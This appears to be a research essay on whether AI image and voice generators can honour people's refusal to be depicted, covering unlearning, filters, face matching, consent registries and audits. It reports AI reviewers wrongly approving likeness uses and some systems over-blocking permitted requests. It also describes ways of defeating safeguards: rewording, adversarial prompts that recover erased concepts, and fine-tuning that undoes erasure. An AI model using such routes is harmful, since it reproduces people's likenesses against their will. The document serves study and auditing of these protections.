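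Customers had picked the Sky voice from a short list chosen by OpenAI, and they could no longer pick it after OpenAI withdrew it. This shows, without any need for statistics, that the company controlled this output. OpenAI very probably acted because of the publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit, since Sky had been available for about eight months before the dispute.

### Did the rules change the outputs, or did something else?

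Publicity may reduce unwanted pictures by shaming users into stopping, in which case the company's rule makes little difference. Or it may reduce them through the system's design, by pushing the company to change its rule, which then stops users who would have carried on.

With Sora, legal pressure probably affected OpenAI more than its users. Altman attributed the new rule for characters to feedback, including from rightsholders. But CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) reported that Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had warned that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". Few people making jokes about Pikachu probably expected Nintendo to sue them, and OpenAI had much more to lose than they did.

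X's measures may offer a way to separate these causes. Besides the general block on the Grok account, X said it would prevent users from generating certain images of real people in places where those images were illegal. Researchers could send the same requests from neighbouring countries with different laws. The model and the worldwide publicity would be the same, so a large difference in results would suggest that the local block had an effect. Researchers would also have to check how many users got round the block by disguising their location.

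An earlier audit of X suggests how much the legal category of a complaint can matter. In a 2024 study described by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues reported sexual images to the platform. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. The images were of the same kind, so the difference probably comes from platforms' stronger legal incentives to act on copyright complaints.

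This may also explain whose objections produced quick changes at OpenAI. Studios owned copyrights, and Johansson had lawyers and a worldwide audience. Private individuals usually have neither, so they cannot count on a public outcry to change a company's rule. They made up nearly a quarter of the people targeted in the later Grok data, though this share is very approximate because the AI model that sorted targets into categories was right only about half the time.

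### The actors' letter of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, performers including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench published an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the British culture secretary. Equity, the performers' union that organised the letter, wants people to have "personality rights" over their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. The signatories want these rights for performers, politicians and the general public, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Equity said more than 5,000 of its members had signed, and Bryant (2026) gives a total of more than 6,000 signatories in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*.

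*Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the letter also accuses AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works" to train their models. Giving actors a right over their faces would not resolve this complaint, which is about training on films rather than imitating their stars. A company could also license every film it trained on and still let users put the stars' faces in new ones.

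Ofcom's case against X rests partly on existing duties to protect people in Britain from intimate images shared without consent. The letter's warning that "lifelike digital replicas can be generated by anyone and made to do anything", and that no protections exist, is therefore too strong. It is closer to the truth for a clothed and flattering portrait of an actor, which those duties do not cover.

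Thousands of performers have now signed public objections, but a company that acts only on its own opt-out form could treat those who haven't completed it as if they had never objected. A law could require companies to recognise refusals expressed elsewhere. It would also have to settle what companies may do before anyone objects. If it only let people complain about existing replicas, companies could still make replicas by default, and actors would have to find a video before they could complain about it.

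## Can a system be built to honour a refusal?

A company that has decided its image generator should not draw the actor can act on the training data, the trained model, or the requests and pictures that pass through its service.

| Method | Input | Operation | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exclusion | The collection of training pictures | The developer deletes pictures of her before training | The model learns nothing from her pictures |
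| Unlearning | A trained model, plus her name or a photograph | Engineers alter the weights | The model draws somebody else when a user asks for her |
| Request filter | The user's prompt and any uploaded pictures | A program looks for signs that the user wants her | The service declines before drawing anything |
| Output matching | The finished picture or recording | A recognition program compares it with her stored face or voice | The service withholds anything that matches |
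| Consent registry | The people and works in the request, and the intended use | A program looks up what each person has permitted | The service makes only what they have permitted |

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two aims that people often confuse. Removal eliminates the influence of particular data on a model's weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whatever the weights contain. An actor who objects to a company training a model on her photographs wants removal, while one who objects to AI portraits of her wants suppression. A company can achieve either without the other.

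### Leaving her out of the training data

To leave the actor out, the developer first has to find her pictures. Captions identify some and face recognition can find more, but neither is perfect. The developer also has to decide which pictures count. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request like hers should cover family photographs that include other people, or pictures with her only in the background. If the developer has already trained a model, it must train a new one from scratch on the remaining data, which is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

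If the developer finds every picture of her, typing her name should no longer produce her face. But other people's pictures of her are easy to miss. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a model could learn the actor's face from fans' snapshots even if its developer excluded every picture from her website.

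Users can also supply what the training data lacks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, studied a speech generator that copies a voice from a recording as short as three seconds. They trained a new model from scratch without ten people's recordings, then gave it a recording of each person to copy. The average similarity between the copies and the real voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. Recordings of two different people score about 0.17, so exclusion achieved roughly 4% of the fall needed to make the copies sound like different people. The model had learned how to copy voices in general, and the recording supplied the particular voice. Portrait generators that start from an uploaded photograph have the same weakness.

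Styles are no easier to protect this way. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on about nine million photographs, after filtering out nearly all paintings and drawings. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. When asked which pictures better matched an artist's style, 76.2% of people preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to those that Stable Diffusion made from the artist's name alone. The researchers welcome this as a way for artists to opt in, but admit that restricting training data may not protect a style that anyone can copy from a few examples.

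Exclusion can also miss pictures of the actor that an earlier model generated. A developer that excludes photographs by source website will not find these pictures. Hutiri and colleagues point out that nobody can trace the people whose work made the synthetic data possible.

### Removing her from a trained model

Unlearning is meant to spare the developer from training a new model. Researchers originally wanted to delete the influence of particular records, but most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, says that truly removing that influence often requires changing all of a model's weights, which is hard at scale and can make the model worse.

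Kim and colleagues developed a method of this kind for voices. Their speech generator reads a text in a random voice when it has no recording to copy. They trained it to produce the same random-voice output when it received that text with a refuser's recording, and kept training it to copy everyone else. They chose random voices because a user could easily reverse a fixed disguise, such as a higher pitch. The similarity score for the ten refusers fell from 0.708 to 0.169, about the level for two strangers, while the score for other people fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. The method also worked on someone whose voice had never been in the training data, which data exclusion cannot do.

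*IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a similar method for generators that make portraits from an uploaded photograph. The method needs one photograph of the person who refuses. The researchers swap another face into it and compare how the generator's image reader, which turns photographs into numbers, represents the two versions. The numbers that differ most carry identity. The researchers then retrain the image reader to change those numbers for the refuser and leave other people's alone. When 54 people compared portraits made before and after the retraining, they thought a pair showed the same person about 7% of the time if the system had unlearned one person, and 12.5% if it had unlearned five.

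Other tools add invisible noise to a photograph so that generators cannot use it properly. Shi and colleagues consider this impractical, because every picture of a person would need the noise, and a malicious user can find an old picture or secretly take a new one.

It is unclear whether unlearning would work for the thousands of people who might refuse a popular generator. Shi and colleagues needed 1,000 training steps for one person and 12,000 for five. Kim and colleagues' results were about as good for ten people as for one, but *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports much weaker results from the same method on another speech generator. Similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, after 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. A company that had to repeat this for every new batch of refusals would always have a backlog.

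A model may also still be able to produce a concept that unlearning appears to have removed. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of erasing objects and painting styles from an image generator. After one of the gentler methods, a classifier found the erased concept in only 4.4% of the pictures made with ordinary prompts. But when the researchers searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, the figure rose to 71.2%. The model had learned to avoid the concept but could still draw it. A harsher method kept the figure at 0.6% in both tests, but it damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated subjects, which the classifier recognised in only 52.2% of pictures, compared with 75.0% after the gentler method.

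Lu and colleagues did not test the faces of real people, so the figures for the actor could differ. If the pattern holds, though, a company has to choose between an erasure that determined users can defeat and one that makes the generator worse for everybody. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), erasure methods that rely on particular prompts can also miss other wordings, while methods guided by example pictures can suppress unrelated things that look similar.

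### Filtering requests

A request filter, such as the refusal list in Case B, is much quicker to set up. The company can add a name on the day someone refuses and delete it if she changes her mind, without changing the model. It can also tell users why it declined their request, whereas a model that has unlearned her may draw a stranger without explanation.

Filters that look for names miss misspellings and descriptions. A language model can catch many of these, but it has to guess whom the user means. A user may also upload a photograph with no name and write a prompt such as "put her on a beach", in which case the system has to recognise the face to stop the request.

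### Matching faces and voices

A face recognition program turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. Two pictures of the same person usually give similar lists. An image service could store a template for each person who has refused, compute one for each face in a finished picture, and withhold the picture if any of its templates is close enough to a stored one. The check would not depend on how the user worded the request. Researchers already use such programs to check unlearning. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026), for example, uses a face recogniser separate from the generator to test whether a model still produces someone it should have forgotten.

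False matches become more common as the list of refusers grows. Suppose the program makes a false match once in a million comparisons. If 1,000 people have refused, an invented face has about a 0.1% chance of matching at least one of them. With 100,000 refusers the chance is about 10%, assuming that the errors are independent, so the service would withhold about one in ten pictures of people who do not exist. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes but let through more pictures that really do show refusers. The company could instead compare each picture only with refusers whom the request might plausibly concern, but it would again have to guess what the user meant.

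Voices raise the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one person could stop others with similar voices from using a speech generator.

Lee and colleagues' own system stores voice templates of people who have refused. When a user supplies one of these people's voices, the system alters the model's internal activity as it generates speech, to weaken whatever distinguishes that voice from the average of 30 others. This needs only one recording of the refuser and no retraining, and it can be used for people who were never in the training data. For those people, however, it reduced similarity only from 0.668 to 0.488, so the result still resembled them. A cruder retraining method in the same study reduced similarity to 0.106 for refusers in the training data, but it also made the model much worse at copying permitted voices, for which similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.290. A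 service that has recognised a refuser's voice could avoid this trade-off by declining the request, unless its operator wants to give the user some speech anyway.

### Handing over a face in order to protect it

A company can delete all the actor's photographs, but it has to keep a template or some other record of her face if it wants to recognise her. Bogen and colleagues make this point about Spiderman. Even if a developer removed every trace of him from a model, a filter that blocked pictures of him would still need information about his appearance.

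This is a small burden for a film star, whose face is already everywhere, but a much greater one for a private person who refuses because she does not want AI companies to have her face. She would have to send a photograph to every company whose generator might depict her, including companies that had never heard of her, and trust them to use it only for blocking.

Storing templates instead of photographs helps less than one might expect. *PIU* (2026) examines Arc2Face, a generator that produces realistic faces from a person's embedding, without a photograph or name. Someone who stole a company's templates could use them to make the pictures they were meant to prevent, if the templates were of a type the generator accepts.

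An independent body could hold the templates and tell companies only whether a picture matches. Refusers would then have to trust one organisation instead of dozens, but that organisation would have a very large collection of faces and learn a good deal about the pictures people make.

An opt-in rule avoids part of the problem. If a portrait app accepts only photographs of people who have agreed, its database needs templates only for those people, and the app can reject any uploaded face it does not recognise. But the rule does not work for faces generated from a text description, because the system cannot distinguish an invented woman from a real one whose template it does not have.

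### Asking a registry for permission

Hutiri and colleagues' design starts from an opt-in rule of this kind. Nobody may use a person or work that is not in the registry, so the actor would not have to fill in a form or even know that the service existed. The design has three parts:

- The User Intent Agent is a program that reads the request, works out what the user wants, and picks out any particular people, works or styles. It also reports the answer to the user.
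- The Opt-in Agent determines whether anyone has rights over those things, asks the registry for their conditions, and checks whether the request meets them.
- The Consent Registry is a database of the conditions that people have set. It also handles changes and withdrawals.

People can set conditions for particular works, changes, purposes or platforms. They can give permission for a limited time, withdraw it, and see reports of who has asked. If a request meets every condition, the system generates the output, records whose material it used, and makes those people eligible for payment.

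The design separates what a user wants to start from, called a descriptor, from what the user wants done to it, called a transformation. Hutiri and colleagues show why this matters with a request to make a song from Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. They base Grimes's conditions on a real pilot scheme that she ran with two companies, CreateSafe and TuneCore. The system handles the request as follows:

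1. The User Intent Agent identifies "Rolling in the Deep" as the descriptor and Grimes's voice as the transformation.
2. The Opt-in Agent recognises a song and an artist, and asks the registry about both.
3. The registry has no entry for the song. For Grimes, it returns permission to use her voice as a descriptor and to combine it with a user's original material.
4. The Opt-in Agent finds no permission to use her voice to transform an existing song, so the request fails. It would have failed anyway, because the song is not in the registry.
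5. The User Intent Agent explains this to the user, who could upload an original recording and lyrics and use Grimes's voice with those.

The registry lets Grimes agree to one use of her voice and refuse another, whereas an ordinary block list could only have allowed every use or blocked every use. In their criticisms, Pistilli and Trevelin seemed to call for the narrow, revocable kind of consent that the registry provides.

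Hutiri and colleagues have proposed this system but have not measured how well it would work. They acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately such a system could check permissions, and that users may try to trick it. For example, if the user describes the actor without naming her, the User Intent Agent may classify the request as being about an invented woman, and the Opt-in Agent will have nobody to look up. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) tests whether existing AI systems follow a licence record that accompanies a picture.

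Several people may have rights in one song, and their conditions may conflict. Applying the strictest condition would be simple but would give every session musician a veto. A request for "something like 1970s soul" raises the opposite problem, because nobody can consent on behalf of a genre. Hutiri and colleagues suggest steering users who make such requests towards particular artists, but do not know how best to do it. They also worry that the models work less well for music from outside the Global North, so artists there might gain little from joining.

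Their doubts about who would own and run the registry are harder to answer. The registry would have to work across countries with different laws, and AI companies would have to agree to use it. A company that joined would turn away requests that its competitors accepted, so without a law or strong commercial pressure, few may want to go first.

Withdrawing consent may be difficult even within one service. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several AI agents share a task and someone revokes consent partway through, another agent may carry on as if the consent still held. The Opt-in Agent should therefore check the registry again immediately before each output. Even then, Grimes could not withdraw songs that users had already downloaded.

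Hutiri and colleagues accept that many artists oppose AI in creative work no matter how carefully anyone asks for permission, and that artists would still need regulation and better labour protections.

### Once the weights are public

People who run their own copies of an open-weights model can leave out the registry, the request filter and the output matching. Only changes made to the model itself, by excluding data or unlearning it, are included in the copies.

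Users can also undo those changes. Fine-tuning methods such as DreamBooth can add a new subject to a model using only a few pictures, so someone with that many photographs of the actor can add her even to a model that never contained her.

People may even reverse unlearning by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used several methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited models on four pictures of a dog, as a pet owner might. With one widely used erasure method, the share of attempts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24%. For one set of prompts designed to defeat the erasure, it rose from 20% to 51%, but for another such set it fell from 47% to 24%.

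Li and colleagues also developed a more durable method. They identified parts of the model that fine-tuning tends not to change, and excluded those parts from the erasure. With this method, the first two rates rose only from 0% to 6% and from 10% to 16%. But they acknowledge that neither their method nor similar existing ones can guarantee that a model will not relearn a concept if someone deliberately trains it on examples.

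Unlearning can also expose the people it is meant to protect. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that comparing a model's edited weights with the originals can reveal what the developer erased.

If the actor refuses after the developer releases the weights, the developer can still remove her from the next version and ask download sites to take down the old one. New users would then find it harder to get a model that draws her, although existing copies would keep working.

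## How should designs for honouring refusal be evaluated?

A company that says its generator honours refusals may mean that it intended to honour them, that the design honours them when people use it properly, or that in practice users do not get pictures of people who have refused. These claims roughly match van de Poel's distinction between intended, embodied and realised values, and each needs different evidence.

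Canada's investigation of Grok shows how much the answers can differ. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), X and xAI both said they had never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and xAI's rules forbade users from depicting anyone pornographically. If that is true, the companies meant well, at least on this point.

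Neither company had any way to check whether the person in a picture had agreed. xAI's privacy assessment rated occasional sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The company did not separately assess the Grok account that posted pictures in public threads, saying that it involved no new processing of data.

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March 2026 that its new safeguards had cut violations by about half. The commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved. If it was the roughly three million sexualised images that CCDH had estimated, 1.5 million would remain. xAI gave no figures for Grok's own app and website. The commissioner recommended an annual audit by an independent third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards work.

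### What an audit could measure

A false allow is a use that the system lets through without valid permission, and a false block is a permitted use that it stops. An auditor who measured only false allows would give a perfect score to a service that refused to depict anyone. Measuring both could still miss that a service works perfectly, but only for the few people who manage to register with it. The table therefore proposes nine criteria.

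| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| False allows | Of the requests without valid permission, the share that the system fulfils |
| False blocks | Of the permitted requests, the share that the system stops |
| Respect for scope | Of the requests outside the purpose, medium or period that someone agreed to, the share that the system fulfils |
| Delay after withdrawal | Hours between a withdrawal and the last output that relies on the old permission |
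| Persistence | Share of refusals that still work after the company updates its model, without anyone filing them again |
| Effort | Minutes and number of forms needed to refuse, and the share of people who start and finish |
| Privacy cost | What the refuser must hand over, who can see it and how long they keep it |
| Protection of unknown people | The false-allow rate for private people compared with the rate for celebrities |
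| Appeal | Share of disputed decisions that a human reviews, how long the review takes and how often it changes the result |

Evaluators should report the false-allow rate separately for ordinary requests and for requests from testers who are trying to get round the protection. A service might stop nearly every fan who types the actor's name and still offer her little protection from a determined harasser. Testers can publish the second rate without publishing how they obtained it.

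Scope is hard to measure because the system's record may not match what the person meant. Lawenda found that, depending on the country, 20% to 42% of websites that refuse AI training by naming crawlers named only one company's crawlers. Some owners may have objected only to that company, but others probably did not know about the other companies' crawlers. An auditor would have to ask a sample of refusers what they wanted and compare their answers with the record. Some designs record no scope at all. Hutiri and colleagues point out that artists deciding whether to refuse AI training usually have to either allow every future use of a model or give up all of them, including uses they might like.

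A design can do well on delay and badly on persistence, or the reverse. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model, invites people to email the developers if the training data included their copyrighted work by mistake, and promises that future versions will leave it out. An artist who writes the day after a release must wait for the next one, however promptly the developers reply, but the exclusion should then last as long as the developers keep using the cleaned data. A block list can take effect within an hour but stop working a year later if the engineers who launch a new model forget to connect it.

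### What it costs to refuse

YouTube has an unusually well-documented system for people who object to AI versions of themselves. It finds videos after they have been published. To enrol, a creator must give YouTube a government-issued identity document and a short video of her face, and verification can take up to five days. YouTube then searches newly uploaded videos for her face, and she can ask it to remove those that look altered or AI-generated. If she leaves the scheme, the matching may continue for up to 24 hours.

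YouTube's system reduces privacy for other people as well as the creator. YouTube may keep the creator's name, video and face template for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she withdraws. To find her, it must also scan the faces of everyone else in the new videos, including children, although it says it discards those scans immediately and cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled.

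Enrolling does not give her a veto, because YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that the company also did not guarantee it would remove content that politicians and journalists complained about. This discretion is sensible, but it makes the right of appeal more important. YouTube's instructions for the tool cover how to retract a request but not how to challenge a rejection.

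The company tested the tool with famous creators and, as TechRadar reports, later opened it to all channel owners. That includes many people who are not famous, but a nurse without a channel cannot enrol and has to find any fakes of herself without help.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, quotes a user who wanted to stop a platform from training on their messages. The company asked for screenshots showing that its models already held the user's personal information. "Why do they have to violate my privacy first," the user asked. One post does not show how common such demands are. Auditors could find out by watching a few dozen ordinary people try to refuse and recording how long each took, what the company asked for and where people gave up.

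Identity checks help prevent impostors from answering in somebody else's name. But falsely granting permission does more harm than falsely refusing it, because strangers can then make pictures that the actor cannot get back, whereas a false refusal only deprives her fans of some pictures until she corrects the record. A company could therefore reasonably demand strong proof of identity from people who grant permission and much weaker proof from people who refuse.

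### Ren's test of licence records

In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Yan Ren of Singapore Management University tested whether AI systems act on a record of what someone has permitted. Ren was the only subject and used three pictures: a photograph, an edited version of it and a portrait that ChatGPT had generated from it. Ren sent 1,014 requests to the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen Chat and Kimi between 22 and 24 November 2026.

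In most runs, the system acted as the reviewer for an image platform. It received a picture, a plain-text licence record and a request from the marketing team of an invented company, which wanted to use the picture in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Under the rule in the prompt, using a real person's likeness required that person's valid authorisation for that purpose at that time. The system had to say whether it would allow the use, block it or ask for verification.

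In the first experiment, Ren varied the licence record between six states. In a separate set of runs, the prompt contained no rule and asked the system to write instructions for generating an advertisement featuring the person, plus a caption. The table gives the results for the main English-language test, with 60 runs per state, and for the test without a rule, with 15.

| What the record showed | Correct answer under the rule | Allowed, with the rule | Fulfilled, without the rule |
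|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for this purpose | Allow | 60 of 60 | 15 of 15 |
| No record | Ask for verification | 0 of 60 | 4 of 15 |
| Refusal | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Permission for the other purpose only | Block | 0 of 60 | 3 of 15 |
| Permission, since withdrawn | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| No record, but the company says she agreed verbally | Ask for verification | 0 of 60 | 5 of 15 |

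Ren repeated the test with a more conversational prompt, with the edited photograph and, on the two Chinese systems, in Chinese. Across the first experiment, there were no false allows in 540 runs without valid authorisation. Without the rule, the systems fulfilled 12 of 75 unauthorised requests. ChatGPT accounted for nine of the 12. Each time, it added a warning about the licence but still produced the finished advertisement, so the warning was little use to the person depicted.

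Blocking a request and asking for verification both prevent the use, but if an applicant has permission and the record is missing, asking for verification also tells them what to do next. ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of the 24 runs where that was the correct answer. Kimi did so in only five and blocked the other 19. An audit that counted only wrongly allowed requests would give the two systems the same score.

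The second experiment added a provenance record, which is data about where a file came from and how it was made. With no licence and no provenance record, the systems allowed none of 29 requests. When Ren added a provenance record, they allowed five of 30, and when that record also listed the company as the file's copyright holder, they allowed eight of 30. All 13 false allows involved the generated portrait, which was labelled in its record as AI-generated, and none involved the photograph, which was labelled as taken by a camera.

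In all 13 cases, the system stated that the rule did not apply because an AI-generated image does not show a real person, but the portrait was recognisably Ren. This mistake could seriously affect the actor if a user made a portrait of her with a generator that labels its pictures honestly, then uploaded it to an advertising service. Because of the label, which exists to prevent deception, the service could treat the portrait as needing nobody's permission.

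An explicit refusal gave much better protection than the absence of a licence. With the rule in the prompt and a refusal on record, the systems allowed none of 30 requests with a provenance record and none of 30 without one. When Ren left out the rule but included both a refusal and a provenance record, one request in 30 succeeded. False blocks were rare, with the systems failing to allow two of 174 authorised requests across all runs with a stated rule.

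These results are encouraging about a narrow task. The systems could read a clear record and apply a clear rule to it, which is what the Opt-in Agent would have to do in the registry that Hutiri and colleagues propose. They did not have to identify the person in the picture, the step at which real services are more likely to fail, because the record referred to "the person shown in the attached image". They also returned only decisions and advertising copy, so the test does not show whether an image generator would have drawn Ren.

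The 1,014 runs also provide much less information than runs with 1,014 different people would. Every picture showed the same person, only one was a generated portrait, and Ren ran each combination of system, picture and record just three times. Ren says the study shows that the mistake about AI-generated images occurs, but not how common it is.

Ren also has a commercial interest in a project with the cloud company Volcengine on the authorised use of artists' likenesses. Evidence that AI systems obey licence records would help such a project. The scoring in the runs with a rule was mechanical, which left little room for bias, but Ren alone finalised the scores for the runs without one. Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company behind one of the five systems, entered the prompts and suggested those scores.

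### What image generators draw

In March 2026, for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,809 prompts to 14 image generators, three of which had open weights. There were nine prompts for each of 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. A third of the prompts named the subject and the rest only described its appearance. The researchers recorded how often each generator declined to produce a picture, and used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge whether the finished pictures showed a recognisable celebrity, character or logo.

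The three open-weights models never declined a prompt. The 11 hosted models declined from about 1% of prompts, for Stability AI's models, to about 50%, for Amazon's Titan Image G2. All 14 models produced recognisable subjects for more than 10% of the prompts, and six did so for more than 40%.

Prompts that named the subject produced a recognisable picture about half the time, compared with 27% to 28% for prompts that described it instead. The three strictest generators declined about 80% of the prompts containing names, and most of those they accepted were for logos. This suggests that the companies behind them check prompts against lists of names. The companies do not say so, and their error messages mention only some kind of content moderation.

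Descriptions of celebrities produced a recognisable person in about 8% of attempts, while descriptions of superheroes and villains succeeded in nearly half. The companies may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered the faces, but the descriptions were also vague. The one for the actor Daniel Craig mentioned short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which would fit many men. A more precise description might work better, so the 8% is little evidence of how well the protection would withstand a deliberate attempt.

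The vision-language model used for judging was right only 67.7% of the time on a separate set of 14,809 pictures that people had labelled, and it tended to detect celebrities and characters that were not there. The researchers work at Sony, which owns many films, games and songs and so has an interest in how well generators protect them.

Hoag and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had given permission, which is the main limitation for a study of refusal. Their rates therefore cannot show whether a person's answer makes any difference to what a generator produces. A generator that blocks pictures of Taylor Swift scores the same whether she has refused, agreed or never been asked. Titan's 50% might include many false blocks, and the open models' recognisable pictures might include some that the people in them would have welcomed.

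The test also leaves out people who are not famous. The researchers compared more and less famous subjects, but a language model had suggested the names, so even the less famous ones were known well enough to appear in its training data. Other researchers' tests have the same gap. *ReVision* (2026), for instance, uses a program that recognises only a fixed set of celebrities to measure how well a method hides people's identities, so it could not tell whether a picture shows somebody's neighbour. Yet people also make fakes of those who are not famous. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models that users had adapted to depict particular people. Many depicted celebrities, but others depicted less prominent people, often based on their social media profiles.

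A better test would vary permission, as Ren did, and also make pictures, as Hoag and colleagues did, since neither study did both. Researchers could recruit 200 volunteers, a few of them famous, and randomly assign each to record a permission, record a refusal or say nothing. They would then request the same harmless portraits of everyone, uploading photographs of the volunteers whom models can't depict from a name alone, and ask people who know each volunteer whether the portraits look like that person. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups would show that the system responds to refusals. Some volunteers could then withdraw permission, so that the researchers could measure how long the system takes to respond, and the requests could be repeated after the next model update. All the volunteers would have agreed to the experiment, so it would not override anyone's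 real refusal.

### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

Suppose users send an image service a million requests, and 1% of them ask for an image of someone who has refused to be depicted. The service should block those 10,000 requests, and we assume the other 990,000 are permitted.

- With a false-allow rate of 2%, the service fulfils 200 of the 10,000. If each concerns a different person, it reproduces 200 people's likenesses against their will.
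- With a false-block rate of 1%, it stops 9,900 permitted requests.

The company's service handles 98.99% of requests correctly. A service with no protection at all would be right 99% of the time, because 99% of the requests are permitted, yet it would reproduce all 10,000 unwanted likenesses. Overall accuracy is therefore a useless measure when refusals are rare. Users may also find even a good filter annoying, because slightly more than half of the 19,700 requests this one blocks are permitted.

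A filter of this kind usually scores each request for how likely it is to concern someone who has refused, and somebody has to choose the threshold score at which the service blocks a request. If a stricter threshold cut the false-allow rate to 0.5% and raised the false-block rate to 4%, the service would reproduce 50 unwanted likenesses instead of 200, but block 39,600 permitted requests instead of 9,900. The change would prevent 150 unwanted likenesses and add 29,700 mistaken blocks, so it is worthwhile only if an unwanted likeness is more than 198 times as bad as a mistaken block.

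Like the choice between opt-out and opt-in rules, the right threshold may differ between sexual images and birthday cartoons. A company should therefore set separate thresholds for different kinds of image and publish the error rates for each.

Companies can sometimes reduce both errors at once by using a better recognition program or by asking the user for proof of permission in doubtful cases. Once they have done what they can, reducing one error further increases the other. *OVERT* (2025) tested image generators with 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones, and found a strong trade-off between avoiding harmful pictures and fulfilling harmless requests.

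Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, an argument that Pitt borrowed. For example, we should want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

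Different institutions accept different errors for this reason. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. A filter for sexual images should likewise accept many false alarms to avoid missing a violation, while a filter for political cartoons should be more willing to miss some violations to avoid blocking legitimate cartoons.

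Rudner considered the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is, and can leave others to decide whether to act on it. He replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Richard Jeffrey and others have rejected this reply, and the dispute continues. This dispute makes little difference to an image service, which must either provide the picture or withhold it and cannot answer with a probability. Engineers can report how the errors change as the threshold moves, but whoever picks the threshold makes a value judgement about how many blocked requests are acceptable to prevent one unwanted likeness.

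With the invented figures, a company that knows both error rates and keeps the laxer threshold acts as if an unwanted likeness were no more than 198 times as bad as a mistaken block.

Auditors also take an inductive risk when they decide that they have tested enough. Ren's 540 runs produced no false allows, but even if they had been independent tests of typical requests, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example above, that rate would mean about 55 unwanted likenesses.

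*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the number of tests needed on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or to delay release unnecessarily. A regulator who begins undecided and thinks the first error is 100 times as bad as the second needs at least 915 tests without a failure if an unsafe model would fail once in 100 attempts, and 9,204 if it would fail once in 1,000. Ruling out a rare harm can therefore take a very large number of tests, which is a reason to keep counting failures after release. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that drawing conclusions from benchmark scores involves weighing the consequences of being wrong.

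### Why a perfect score would not be enough

A service could pass every test in the table, with no false allows and no false blocks, and still be enforcing a bad rule, because auditors count those mistakes by comparing its decisions with that rule.

Ren's rule was opt-in, so allowing a portrait of someone with no licence on record counted as a mistake. Under an opt-out rule, the same decision would have been correct, and blocking the portrait would have been a false block. A service following either rule could score perfectly if the auditors had adopted the same rule.

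*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image filters can adapt to different policies. One policy, for a celebrity news site, allows portraits of celebrities because they are the site's main content. Another, for a fan convention, blocks celebrities' faces to protect their privacy. An ideal filter would allow a celebrity's portrait under the first policy and block the same portrait under the second. The test is useful for measuring whether a filter can follow instructions, but even a perfect score would not show whose instructions were right.

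A rule can also fail in cases that its authors did not consider. *VisualErase* (2026) reports a test in September 2026 in which an image service based on one of OpenAI's GPT models was asked to alter a photograph of Taylor Swift so that nobody could identify her. The service made a picture, then rejected it. When the task was described more plainly, the service rejected the request because it involved a public figure. That was correct if the rule is that nobody may edit pictures of public figures, but if the rule is meant to protect people's likenesses, the service stopped someone from removing one. Similarly, a system that followed Ren's rule perfectly would block a cartoon of a minister who had refused, even if the public's interest in criticising him outweighed his objection.

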